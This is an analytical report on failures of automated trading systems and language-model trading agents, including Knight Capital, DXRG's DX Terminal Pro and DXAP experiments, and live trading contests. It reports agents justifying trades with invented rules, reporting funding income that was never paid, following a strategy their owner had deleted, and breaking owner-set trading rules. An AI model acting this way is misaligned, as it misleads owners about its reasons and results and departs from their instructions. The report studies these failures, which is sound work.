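The classic accident in automated trading predates language-model agents. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold 397 million shares by mistake and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight agreed to this settlement order without admitting or denying its findings.

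Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers.

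When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer track how much of an order had been filled, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. Lobstar Wilde failed in a similar way. The size of its holding was on the public blockchain, but it didn't use that information in its decision.

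Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the Power Peg error before trading began, but staff didn't generally read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and they began running Power Peg too. The SEC observed that without proper controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

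Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when part of the firm used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, far less than it had lost in the larger accident.

The Knight case shows that a small error in trading software could cause a ruinous loss without any AI. It is also much better documented than the recent cases, because a regulator investigated the firm and published its findings, whereas the main source on Lobstar Wilde is the person who built it.

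### What case reports can't show

A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it can show the route. This is valuable for testing. A developer who has read Pash's account can give an agent a wallet with forgotten tokens in it, restart the session and see what the agent sends. The route is also more general than the accident, since any agent that rebuilds its memory after a crash could misjudge what it owns. (Records from larger groups of agents show how memory errors arise in ordinary use.)

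Case reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many accidents there have been, including unreported ones, or how many times one could have occurred. At Robinhood's rate of almost 30 million tool uses a day, one serious accident per million uses would mean about 11,000 accidents a year on that platform, while one per 10 billion would mean about one a year. A handful of published stories is compatible with either rate, depending on how many accidents become public.

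The known cases became public for unusual reasons. Lobstar Wilde announced its own mistake to thousands of followers, and anyone could look up the transfer on the blockchain. The egg purchase happened to a newspaper columnist, whose own article is the only report of it in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. Anthropic chose to publish its shop's losses. A customer whose agent buys twice as many shares as intended in a private account may sell the extra shares without telling anyone.

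Small errors also tend to be mentioned only in passing, in reports about something else. *AI Is Independently Trading Stocks* (Woolf, 2025) describes real-money tests in which agents beat their benchmarks, and it treats the duplicate orders and wrong stock symbols in a $1,000 test as a side note. Silent failures are even less likely to become public. The egg purchase and the cloud bill were noticed because a card was charged, but an agent that pays slightly too much on every trade triggers no such alert.

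This bias probably makes dramatic, sudden losses look like a larger share of all failures than they are. The missing cases are failures too, so the bias doesn't imply that agents are safer than the stories suggest. Estimating the failure rate requires complete records from a known group of agents, including the days when nothing went wrong.

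## How real-money agents misread rules, fees and their own memory

From 26 February to 18 March 2026, DX Research Group (DXRG), a ten-person team working on AI and cryptocurrency, ran an experiment called DX Terminal Pro. The team let 3,505 people each fund one trading agent with real money and logged every decision the agents made. Over the 21 days, the agents called their language model 7.5 million times and made about 300,000 blockchain transactions. About 4 percent of the calls led to a transaction, so most of the log consists of decisions to do nothing. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents misread their instructions and how the team tried to fix this.

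### What owners set and what agents decided

The agents traded 12 memecoins, joke cryptocurrencies with no business behind them. Each agent had a vault, a blockchain account that held its owner's ether. Owners could pause their agent, order an emergency sale or withdraw uninvested ether, but they could not choose trades. Every trade cost 2.3 percent in fees, so an agent that bought a token and sold it at the same price lost about 4.5 percent.

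All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open model from 2025. They behaved differently mainly because their owners chose different settings on five sliders, which skills.sh's *DX Terminal Pro*, a guide to controlling the agents from other software, describes as follows:

| Slider | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trading activity | Rare trades, made with high conviction | Frequent, opportunistic trades |
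| Asset risk | Safer, steadier tokens | Riskier tokens with more upside |
| Trade size | Small positions | Large positions |
| Holding style | Short-term | Patient |
| Diversification | A few concentrated positions | Many positions |

Owners could also write up to eight strategies in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry time. The harness put the sliders and strategies into the prompt, where the model could misunderstand them. Software outside the model enforced the owner's limits on trade size and slippage, so the model could not exceed them.

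About every five minutes, the harness built a new prompt from the owner's settings, market data, the vault's holdings and a list of the agent's recent actions. The model had to reply with exactly one tool call, either buy, sell or observe (do nothing). Software then checked the call and submitted valid trades. An agent that ran for the whole event repeated this loop more than 6,000 times.

### One sentence about fees

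Before launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It ran test markets with around 2,000 agents and replayed 3,000 saved situations through different versions of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted 4,900 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it acts, by the apparent reason for each decision.

The clearest result came from moving one sentence in the prompt, "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees". In version 2.8 it was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited it in 3 percent of reasoning traces. In version 2.9 the team moved it, unchanged, to the first paragraph, and agents cited it in 74 percent of traces.

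Many agents then put too much weight on the 2.3 percent fee and did not trade even when they detected a price move. Fees were the leading reason in 32.5 percent of decisions to observe rather than trade. That share fell below 10 percent after the team mentioned the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily moves of 10 to 50 percent.

It is easy to overestimate how much the fee matters in such a market. If an agent puts $100 into a token that rises 10 percent and then sells, it has about $105 after paying the fee on both trades. If the token falls 10 percent instead, the agent has about $86. The fee looks small next to daily moves of that size, but the size of the moves gives the agent no reason to expect a profit.

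The jump from 3 to 74 percent may not be entirely due to the moved sentence, because version 2.9 also added numerical guidance on how often to trade, though this can hardly explain such a large jump in mentions of fees. A bigger problem is that reasoning traces show what an agent wrote, which may not be what determined its choice. In another DXRG test, which swapped the names of tokens but kept the real market data, models favoured tokens named after animals even when they cited the data in their explanations. So moving the sentence changed what agents wrote about, but its effect on their trades is less certain.

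The order of instructions also mattered. When the prompt gave general advice about pacing before saying that an owner's high-priority strategies could override it, the advice still kept agents from trading in 68.6 percent of observations. The team had to put the exception before the pacing advice.

### Limits that became targets

The guidance added in version 2.9 gave a minimum share of turns on which agents should observe, based on the activity level the owner had set on a slider. The team meant these numbers loosely, but the agents treated them as targets. By version 2.12, agents at level 5, the highest setting, traded on 8.3 percent of turns, less than agents at level 4 (12.9 percent) or at level 3, the middle setting (10.7 percent).

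Agents also misread limits on position size. They took "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold equal amounts of each token, and some traded towards that split every turn. If one of three equal holdings rises to 40 percent of the vault, such an agent sells some of it and pays 2.3 percent to restore a split that no rule required. Likewise, if a customer lets an agent spend up to $2,000 on Halden Foods, the agent could always spend the full amount.

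The team replaced the percentages with comparative wording, which put the activity levels back in the right order. The fix still worked during the real event, when agents traded on 2.8 percent of turns at the lowest activity setting and 16.8 percent at the highest, or about 170 and 1,000 trades for an agent that ran throughout.

Some agents also treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade, giving explanations such as "last trade was 6 ticks ago". A tick is one turn of the agent's loop, and the five-minute interval between ticks was only a feature of the software. The team therefore told agents not to trade on a fixed rhythm and filtered repeated observations out of their memory. Barton and colleagues report that such reasoning became less common but give no figures. Agents still had to keep track of time because the final prompt included waiting periods, such as eight ticks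 between selling a token and buying it back.

### Rules that nobody wrote

In early tests, 57 percent of decisions to sell cited a rule that didn't exist, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". The prompt contained a lot of legalistic wording, and agents seem to have treated their own past decisions as precedents. Suppose an agent sells a token after an 8 percent drop and notes that it is following its 8 percent rule. On the next turn it reads this note, which looks like evidence that the rule exists.

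These are silent failures. Barton and colleagues point out that when a coding agent invents a function name, the program fails its tests. But a sale based on an invented rule is still a valid order, and the agent can keep paying fees to follow that rule while its memory makes the rule look better established.

The team removed the legalistic wording, told agents that past decisions show what they did, not what they should do, and banned invented thresholds and named rules. The share of sell decisions that cited invented rules fell to 3 percent. The team made several changes, so it is hard to tell which worked. The ban may also have hidden part of the problem, since an agent barred from mentioning "Rule A" can still make the same sale and give a more respectable reason.

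The results with real money were worse. In a September follow-up, Barton and colleagues reported that fabrication affected 13.3 percent of trades, falling to 6.1 percent over the three weeks. It affected between 41 and 54 percent of observations throughout. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 3 percent, which covered only decisions to sell. Still, anyone who read only the April paper, which reported the fall from 57 to 3 percent, would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

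The team didn't change the prompt during the event, so the fall to 6.1 percent must have had another cause, perhaps a change in the market or in which agents were still active. Agents decided to do nothing for a partly invented reason at least three million times. Most of these decisions probably cost the owner nothing, but ignoring a stop-loss for an invented reason could be very expensive.

### A crash that came with compensation

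The tournament had an unusual rule called reaping. According to a press release by DXRG (2026), the token with the lowest market value would be eliminated at regular intervals from day 7 until one remained. Holders of an eliminated token received compensation in proportion to their holdings.

In a test before launch, the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. They took the crash as proof that buying the token had been a mistake. Selling would look like prudent risk control on a price chart, but if an agent's DOGPANTS would sell for $30 and entitle the vault to $50 of compensation if held, selling would lose $20 plus the fee.

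The agents' prompt had emphasised the crash. The team rewrote that passage to explain the compensation first, with details taken almost directly from the event's published rules, and left agents to decide what to do. In the affected test group, the share of available money that agents invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent, the largest change from any of the team's revisions. In ordinary markets, a share price drops on the day the company pays a large dividend, and an agent that sees only the price could make much the same mistake by taking the drop for bad news.

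### When sliders and strategies disagree

In DX Terminal Pro, an owner could set the trading-activity slider to 1, the lowest setting, and also write a strategy demanding constant trading. The slider generally had the larger effect. Agents at the lowest setting traded on 3.95 percent of turns with such a strategy and 1.51 percent without one. The strategy therefore more than doubled their trading but left it far below the 16.8 percent typical of the highest setting.

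DXRG's next system had the opposite problem. Its 500 to 599 agents traded perpetual futures between June and August 2026, mostly with pretend money, and owners had the same five kinds of slider. The text often overrode the sliders, and agents traded much more often than their sliders allowed. An owner who moved from one system to the other could not have told from the controls that their meaning had changed.

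Owners create some of these conflicts themselves. An agent can't follow a strategy to hold forever while obeying a slider set to short-term holding, and Barton and colleagues suggest that software should point out the contradiction before trading begins. Vague instructions also seem to do badly. Owners who specified when to sell or which settings to change finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. Of the 87 owners who configured their agents but never used the chat, 41 percent made a profit. Those owners may have been more experienced or careful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that better instructions improved results.

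### Following a deleted strategy

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because it had forgotten that it owned them, but agents can also make mistakes by relying on outdated notes. The DX Terminal Pro team decided against letting agents search their old notes because prices, settings and strategies kept changing, so a note that was true when written was often false by the time the agent found it. Instead, the harness read the vault's holdings and the owner's active strategies on every turn and added only a short list of recent actions. An agent that gets its balance this way can't carry forward a wrong share count like the one in the Nvidia example.

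Agents in the later system kept their own memory files, and the September paper describes an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted. It was still citing the strategy three weeks later. The trades matched the agent's notes, so finding the error required comparing the trades with the owner's current settings.

Other agents reported income from funding, the regular payments between traders that keep the price of a perpetual future close to the market price, although the test software never paid any. About two thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were compactions, which are supposed to shorten a file, but 40 percent of the compactions made it longer.

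Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to make less money, with a correlation of −0.2. This is weak evidence that writing notes does harm, since an agent that is losing money may have more to write about. The deleted strategy is stronger evidence because the agent gave the old text as its reason. But it is a single case from a system that mostly used pretend money, and the paper doesn't report how many other agents did the same.

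### Buying and selling together

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak they made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they all read the same market data, and each purchase increased the volume and price momentum that other agents saw on their next turn. Of the 908 vaults that bought on launch day, only 82 still held the token when DXRG later checked, and 89 percent of those 82 were losing money.

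Agents also sold in groups. In the largest case, they made 438 sales of POOPCOIN, typically less than ten seconds apart. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, defined as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is low for such a busy market. If all 300,000 transactions were trades, spread evenly over 12 tokens and divided equally between buying and selling, there would have been about four sales of each token every ten minutes, so many of the cascades may have been ordinary busy periods.

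As evidence that agents disagreed with one another, the paper also reports that 92.9 percent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. But a period counts even if it has only one sale among 400 purchases, so this figure is compatible with severe herding. Portfolios became more alike during the event, though partly because the tournament kept removing tokens and left agents with fewer to choose from.

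It is unclear how much of the herding came from using one model. Human traders also chase rising memecoins, and the agents shared a prompt template and a data feed as well as a model. Whatever the cause, the agents' errors weren't independent. A person who misreads a compensation rule harms only one account, but a fault in a shared prompt can make thousands of agents sell at once, and each sale lowers the price for the others.

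### What the 99.9 percent leaves out

DXRG reports that the blockchain completed 99.9 percent of transactions. The figure covers only trades that had passed the harness's checks. It leaves out tool calls that the software couldn't read and trades that it rejected, for example because the vault had too little money.

In a made-up example, agents try to trade 1,250 times. The software can't read 50 of the attempts and rejects another 200 for breaking a rule. It submits the remaining 1,000, and 999 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9 percent because it counts only submitted trades, but only about 80 percent of the attempts led to a trade. The agents' actual rejection rate may have been much lower than in this example. The September paper by Barton and colleagues lists its 99.9 percent settlement rate among its limitations because the figure comes only from DXRG's internal records.

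A high settlement rate is still useful, because it means that approved orders rarely failed on the way to the blockchain. But it doesn't measure whether the orders were good ideas. Selling DOGPANTS just before the compensation, buying FEET at the peak and selling because of "Rule A" would all count as successes.

The median vault ended with 0.492 times the money its owner had put in, and only 16.2 percent of vaults made a profit. An agent that only observed on every turn would have kept its owner's ether and done at least as well as about 84 percent of the others. Some of the improvements made before launch look less impressive as a result, because the team judged its fixes partly by whether agents invested more of their money and worried less about fees. The fixes did help agents trade, as they had been set up to do, but more activity was not obviously in the owner's interest in this market.

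Owners as a group withdrew 92 percent of the ether they had deposited, a much better result than the median suggests. The two figures can differ because the median counts every vault equally, while the total depends mostly on the large ones. A few vaults may have made large gains, and some owners may have withdrawn ether that their agents never invested.

Misreadings can't explain all the losses, because an agent that understood every rule could easily have lost half its money. The tokens were speculative, the fees were high, and the tournament was designed to eliminate all but one token.

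### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Barton and colleagues conclude that the main gains in reliability came from the harness. Moving the fee sentence and removing the percentages gave good evidence that the harness matters, because the team changed the prompt while keeping the same model. The team made all these comparisons before launch. During the real event, every agent used the same frozen harness, so no group had a worse prompt for comparison.

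The most direct evidence for the claim that the harness matters *more* than the model is a separate internal test of whether models could put together a correct cryptocurrency trade. Claude 4 succeeded 87 percent of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 succeeded 96 percent of the time in March 2026. With DXRG's harness improvements, Claude 4.6 reached 99.9 percent. Per 1,000 trades, the better model prevented 90 failures and the harness prevented another 39. By that count the model contributed more, although the harness removed nearly all of the remaining failures. The results don't include the older model with the improved harness, which alone might have prevented most of the original 130 failures.

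The team's own history suggests that the model has to be good enough first. *DX Research Group on the Agent Arena* (Bauman, 2026) is an interview with the team published three days before launch. In it, the founder, who is also the first author of both papers, recalls that the models available for an earlier project failed to execute a good trade 15 percent of the time. The team considered working on something else until the technology caught up, then decided in September 2025 that it had. The team also compared several models on 250 trading situations before choosing Qwen, which suggests it thought the choice of model mattered.

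A later DXRG experiment offers only weak evidence for the opposite view. The team gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models the same 416 situations from the newer system and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But when the models had to pick a trade, their picks were about as good as chance, so the test could hardly have shown which model was better. The models did differ in consistency: when the team repeated a situation three times, Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of cases and the Qwen models in roughly 90 to 95 percent. This difference must come from the models, because all three worked from the same prompts. It matters to an owner who expects the same instructions to lead to the same trade.

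DXRG also has an interest in the answer, because it builds harnesses and ran the event it studied. Its press release called DX Terminal Pro possibly "the most insane DeFi experiment ever conceived". Barton and colleagues did report the median loss and the agents' continuing fabrication, though neither helps to sell the platform. They could test their claim at fairly low cost by running the 3,000 saved situations through an early and a late version of the prompt with several models, including the stronger ones released since. If the newer models made few of these mistakes even with the early prompt, much of the work on the harness would have been compensating for one 2025 model's weaknesses.

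## How deployed agents size positions and fail to close them

DXAP, DXRG's later system for trading perpetual futures, let agents use leverage. Roughly 100 of its more than 500 agents were active at any time between June and August 2026. They traded about 100 assets at live Hyperliquid prices, and most started with $10,000 of pretend money. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the model Qwen3.7-plus. Barton and colleagues analysed the 6,400 positions that agents closed between 8 June and 24 July. Together, the agents had lost about $217,000 by 26 July, and would still have lost $148,000 if trading had been free.

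### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Barton and colleagues measured how volatile the price was in the 24 hours before the agent entered each position, then sorted the positions into six equal groups, from least to most volatile.

| Group | Volatility per hour (basis points) | Median leverage | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
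| 1 (calmest) | 30.8 | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 5 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 93.9 | 5 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 121.8 | 5 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 6 (wildest) | 175.2 | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Volatility was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile group than in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in both. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is the hourly figure times the square root of 24, or about 1.5 percent for the calmest group and 8.6 percent for the most volatile. At leverage 5, a move of that size in the wrong direction would wipe out 7.5 percent of the money behind a position in the calmest group and 43 percent in the most volatile. To match the calmest group's risk, an agent in the most volatile group would have had to cut its leverage to about 0.9, which means not borrowing at all.

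The agents seem to have been about equally bad at picking trades in calm and volatile markets. Without the liquidated positions, the median return still fell from −8.5 to −53.6 basis points as volatility rose, but each loss was about 0.3 times its group's hourly volatility. The agents' mistakes cost more in volatile markets because prices moved further and the positions were no smaller.

An agent's leverage depended mostly on how its owner had set it up. Each step on the risk slider added 0.425 to leverage, and when an owner's written strategy named a figure, the agent usually stayed close to it. The software also steered agents towards assets that had just moved, by showing them a list of the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded. These nine made up 46.5 percent of entries, compared with the 8.9 percent expected from random choice. Agents picked the third-ranked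 gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list.

Professional position-sizing methods take risk into account. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the Kelly criterion, which ties the size of a bet to its expected gain and uncertainty. For a continuously moving price, the formula sets leverage equal to expected return divided by variance. If volatility rises 5.7-fold and the expected return stays the same, leverage should fall by a factor of 32. Traders usually bet only a fraction of the Kelly amount because they may have overestimated the expected return. Barton and colleagues found no evidence that the DXAP agents could predict the direction of prices, and the formula gives a position of zero when the expected return is zero.

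### Most liquidations came from one pair of settings

Of the 6,400 positions, 205 (3.2 percent) ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74 percent of the fleet's gross loss, the total of all losing trades before subtracting gains. A typical $5,000 position at 5x leverage used $1,000 of the agent's money as collateral, so one liquidation could cost an agent about a tenth of its starting account.

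Volatility explains only part of the pattern, since the liquidation rate stopped rising after the third group. The owner's settings explain more. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62 percent) came from agents with a momentum strategy (buying what has been rising) and the trading-frequency slider at its maximum of 5. Agents with these settings held about 11 percent of all positions. Roughly 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of all the others. Momentum agents with the slider below 5 closed 411 positions without a liquidation.

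Barton and colleagues conclude that owners choose this risk when they set up an agent. But owners who want constant momentum trading may also ask for high leverage, so moving the slider from 5 to 4 might not help much by itself. The 128 liquidations involved a combination used by 70 agents, which may have belonged to far fewer people. According to the paper, 6 of 19 users traded real money. If those 19 were all the owners at the time, a few of them could have produced most of the liquidations.

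The team also tested whether a small neural network could spot dangerous orders. It helped only when it was given the order itself as well as the market situation. When it flagged the riskiest 10 percent of orders, it caught 71 of the 205 that later ended in liquidation, while a simpler model using 25 known features caught 57. Flagging every order from the one bad combination would have caught 128 with nearly the same number of false alarms. That comparison favors the rule because the team found the combination in the same data, but the rule would be easy to test on new trades.

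### Calculating the danger without acting on it

DXRG tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in only 45 percent of entries, and they chose the same position sizes whether or not they did. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often, 5.8 percent of the time compared with 1.2 percent for the others.

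The calculation probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance to liquidation when they were already planning an aggressive trade. The unchanged position sizes are better evidence than the liquidations that the instruction failed. An agent whose owner has asked for leverage of 10 can correctly calculate that a fall of about 9.6 percent would liquidate the position and still place the order at that leverage.

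Software could set the leverage instead. If it capped the loss from a typical daily move at 10 percent of the money behind a position, the maximum leverage would be 10 percent divided by the daily volatility, or about 6.6 in the least volatile group and 1.2 in the most volatile. Barton and colleagues recommend adjusting leverage for volatility in the order tool, but they had not reported testing this.

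### What a fixed stop and target changed

The agents were also bad at exiting positions. About 43 percent of positions were up at least 3 percent at some point within 24 hours of entry, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues consider this a large missed opportunity.

Much of it is probably hindsight. Prices moving at random, with the volatility of the six groups in the table, would reach a 3 percent gain within 24 hours about 42 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate in the data. These gains could therefore have appeared even if the agents' entries were no good, and nobody can know in advance which gain is the peak. Some of the gains may also have come after the agents had closed their positions, since the median holding time in mid-August was two hours.

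The team made a more useful comparison by recalculating the results of the recorded positions with a fixed rule in place of the agents' own exits. The rule would have closed a position when the price fell 2 percent below the entry price or rose 4 percent above it (reversed for bets on a fall), so a $5,000 position would have lost about $100 or gained about $200. It would have improved the average result by 39 basis points per position, or $19.50 on $5,000, with an uncertainty range of 21.3 to 56.5 basis points.

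About 60 percent of the improvement came from avoiding the 205 liquidations, where the rule saved an average of 717 basis points. A stop would have limited each loss to about 2 percent, so the liquidations must have cost at most about 9 percent of the position on average. At the median leverage of 5, liquidation takes a fall of almost 20 percent, so the liquidated positions probably had much more leverage than that.

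None of the 16 fixed exit rules the team tried made money. The best one lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position, close to the 11 basis points an agent paid in fees to open and close. With a stop at 2 percent and a target at 4 percent, an agent breaks even before fees if it wins one trade in three, which is how often a price with no tendency to rise or fall would reach the target first. Better exits could remove the largest losses, but they couldn't help the agents predict prices.

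The 39 basis points may also depend on the period. The fleet usually bet on rises, and stops help such bets most when a falling price keeps falling. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell 20.4 percent in June 2026. In a choppy market that dipped 2 percent and recovered, the same stop would have closed many trades just before they turned profitable.

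It is less clear why agents held losing positions for so long. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents in an experimental market showed the disposition effect, a human habit of selling winners too early and keeping losers too long. The effect could explain why some DXAP agents held losing positions until liquidation, but not why others let large gains turn into losses.

### Positions that opened without their stop

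In DXAP, opening a position and placing its protective order were separate steps, so a position could open without a stop on the exchange, even if the agent had chosen a sensible one. During one 48-hour window, agents opened 35 positions, but 24 of them had no protection because the software had hit a quota on protective orders and couldn't retry. Barton and colleagues think the most valuable change they could make is a single order that both opens and protects a position.

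Even a stop attached to an opening order may never be placed. Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)* explains that the exchange places attached stops immediately only if the whole opening order fills. Suppose an agent orders 100 units with a stop attached, gets 60 and cancels the rest. The exchange cancels the stop too, leaving the agent with 60 unprotected units unless it places a new one. An active stop can also fail to sell. In Hyperliquid's example, a stop that triggers at $10 with a minimum price of $10 will probably go unfilled if the price jumps from $11 to $9. A lower minimum makes a sale more likely, but at a worse price.

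The software can also hide these failures from the agent. In one of DXRG's model comparisons, 14.9 percent of tool calls returned an error even though the system reported that they had gone through. A monitor that checks only whether a reply came back would record a rejected stop as a success, and an agent that doesn't read the reply carefully might make the same mistake. After placing a stop, the harness should therefore check that it appears in the exchange's list of open orders.

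### Similar results from different models

DXRG replayed recorded situations and scored Claude Fable 5 and the two Qwen 3.7 models by how far their choices fell short of the best available trade. The average shortfalls ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, a difference of about 55 cents on a $5,000 position. Fable 5 was more consistent, but its results were no better, and it cost $203.61 to run, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-plus.

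Every model did about as well as chance in the replay, so an owner who only wants a model to guess the next price move has good reason to choose the cheaper one. But the replay is a poor guide to tasks where skill helps. It also covered only seven days and didn't test whether a model would keep to a loss limit or notice a missing stop over several weeks.

Trading results are a noisy way to compare models. DXRG ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second made $21. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had eight models trade options around company earnings announcements, using data from 2025. Only one of the 28 pairs of models showed a statistically significant difference in returns.

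Models differ more clearly in how well they follow rules. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models paper traded cryptocurrencies and US stocks from 13 April to 13 May 2026, with trading rules written into their instructions. GPT-5.4 complied with the mandatory rules only 68 percent of the time. On a combined score for mandatory and optional rules, it got 0.63, against 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek earned almost identical returns, 5.74 and 5.77 percent, so an owner who looked only at profits would not have known that GPT-5.4 was breaking far more rules.

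Models given the same job can also take very different risks. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reports distinct trading styles and widening gaps in returns after six weeks of live currency trading. Six weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, but differences in risk-taking can matter even when the models predict prices equally well.

### Four agents that kept to their stops

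While agents in the DXAP fleet controlled their own exits, Naja and colleagues studied a system in which software executed the exits. Their company, Hygentra, ran four agents from 12 February to 27 August 2026. For each trade, the model chose the asset, direction, stop and target within a strategy that people had written. The agents closed 2,627 positions, of which 82 percent were simulated and the rest were real orders on Hyperliquid.

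Of the agents' gross loss, 97.5 percent stayed within the stops they had declared. If an agent declares a 1 percent stop and loses 1.2 percent, the first 1 percent counts as inside the stop and the remaining 0.2 percent as outside. The median losing trade closed exactly at its stop, and only 0.8 percent lost more than twice the declared amount. Unlike many people, the agents didn't widen their stops or trade more often after losing.

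| Agent | Loss inside declared stops | Trades won | Needed to break even | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 (reversal) | 99.6% | 55.1% | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Agent-4 (trend following) | 99.1% | 50.8% | 48.0% | +0.062% |
| Agent-3 (breakout) | 98.1% | 42.7% | 41.7% | +0.028% |
| Agent-1 (momentum) | 95.7% | 42.5% | 44.6% | −0.043% |

Agent-1 mostly obeyed its limits and lost money anyway. Its average win was 1.24 times its average loss, so it needed to win 1/(1 + 1.24), or 44.6 percent, of its trades to break even. It won 42.5 percent. If every loss had stopped exactly at the declared level, its average return would have improved only to −0.023 percent. A stop limits the loss on each trade, but an agent with a losing strategy can still lose its money through many small losses.

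Agent-2, the best performer, broke a rule in one of its runs by holding more than the permitted five positions for 28 days, reaching seven at one point. Much of its profit may have come from market conditions, since 76 percent of its trades were bets that prices would fall and Bitcoin dropped 29 percent from its May peak to the end of June. The difference between the best and worst agents wasn't statistically significant.

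The 97.5 percent mainly reflects the software. The model declared a stop, but the software carried it out, and in the simulated trades it did not have to find a real buyer at that price. When a configuration change turned off automatic stops and targets from 13 to 25 August, the models' intentions did not replace them, and other processes had to close 30 positions. The outage happened to be profitable, and without those 30 trades Agent-3's small overall gain would have been a loss.

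Three of Hygentra's four agents also used the same median stop in wild markets as in calm ones. Naja and colleagues count this as evidence of discipline, while Barton and colleagues call much the same behaviour a defect in DXAP. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a constant 1 percent stop keeps the planned loss constant if the position size is constant, but ordinary price movements will trigger it much more often in a wild market. About 89 percent of the Hygentra records don't include position sizes, so the study can't show whether the agents compensated by changing them, or how much money any account made or lost.

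### How much worse real trading might be

DXAP's paper-trading software liquidated positions too late, charged no funding and filled every order at the current price, with no slippage. Hyperliquid liquidates sooner, so real accounts would probably have had more than 205 liquidations. The fixed stop would have prevented more liquidations, but it would have sold at worse prices than the calculation assumed.

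Whether a strategy appears to work can depend on small costs. In another test by Luo and colleagues, eight models traded options that expired the same day, and three made a small average profit. When the researchers raised the assumed slippage from $0.0001 to a more realistic $0.005 per contract, all three profits disappeared.

Pretend money could also make the agents look worse than they would be in real use, because an owner with nothing to lose may choose maximum trading frequency and high leverage just to see what happens. DXAP had some real-money trades, in positions of $14 to $2,000, but Barton and colleagues analysed them together with the pretend ones, so the results don't show whether owners were more careful with their own money.

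The team also compared the agents with human retail traders on Hyperliquid. Over four days in August, agents made money on 41 percent of their trades and the retail traders on 50 percent, although both held positions for about two hours. Over a week, 15 percent of agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of retail accounts.

The four-day difference is weaker than it looks. It rests on 353 agent trades, and Barton and colleagues warn that trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, which makes ordinary error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the agents' true win rate could be between about 28 and 54 percent. The weekly gap is larger, but agents bet on rising prices more often than the retail traders did, so a week of falling prices would hurt them more. The retail sample also came from a public leaderboard, where successful traders may be overrepresented.

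Human accounts on the same exchange also fail often. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (Peng, 2026) followed 10,395 Hyperliquid accounts that had each held at least $25,000. Over 11 months, about a quarter of them (2,621) lost most of their value through trading, excluding three days when the whole market fell. Some of these accounts may have belonged to bots. Peng looked for warning signs such as rising leverage or abandoned stop-loss orders and found none in 69 percent of the cases examined. A simple limit on total losses reacted at least as early as a system that watched for changes in behaviour. An owner who plans to step in when an agent starts acting strangely may therefore get no warning.

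## What live trading contests reveal about reliability

If an agent can fail without warning, its owner has good reason to test it before giving it money. A backtest is the quickest way, since software can run through years of prices in an afternoon, but a language model's training data may include how those years turned out. In live contests, agents trade at current prices, so nobody knows the outcome in advance. Some agents in these contests have traded far too often, broken rules and lost most of their money within weeks. The contests are much better at revealing such failures than at showing which agent is the best trader.

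### Models that remember the answers

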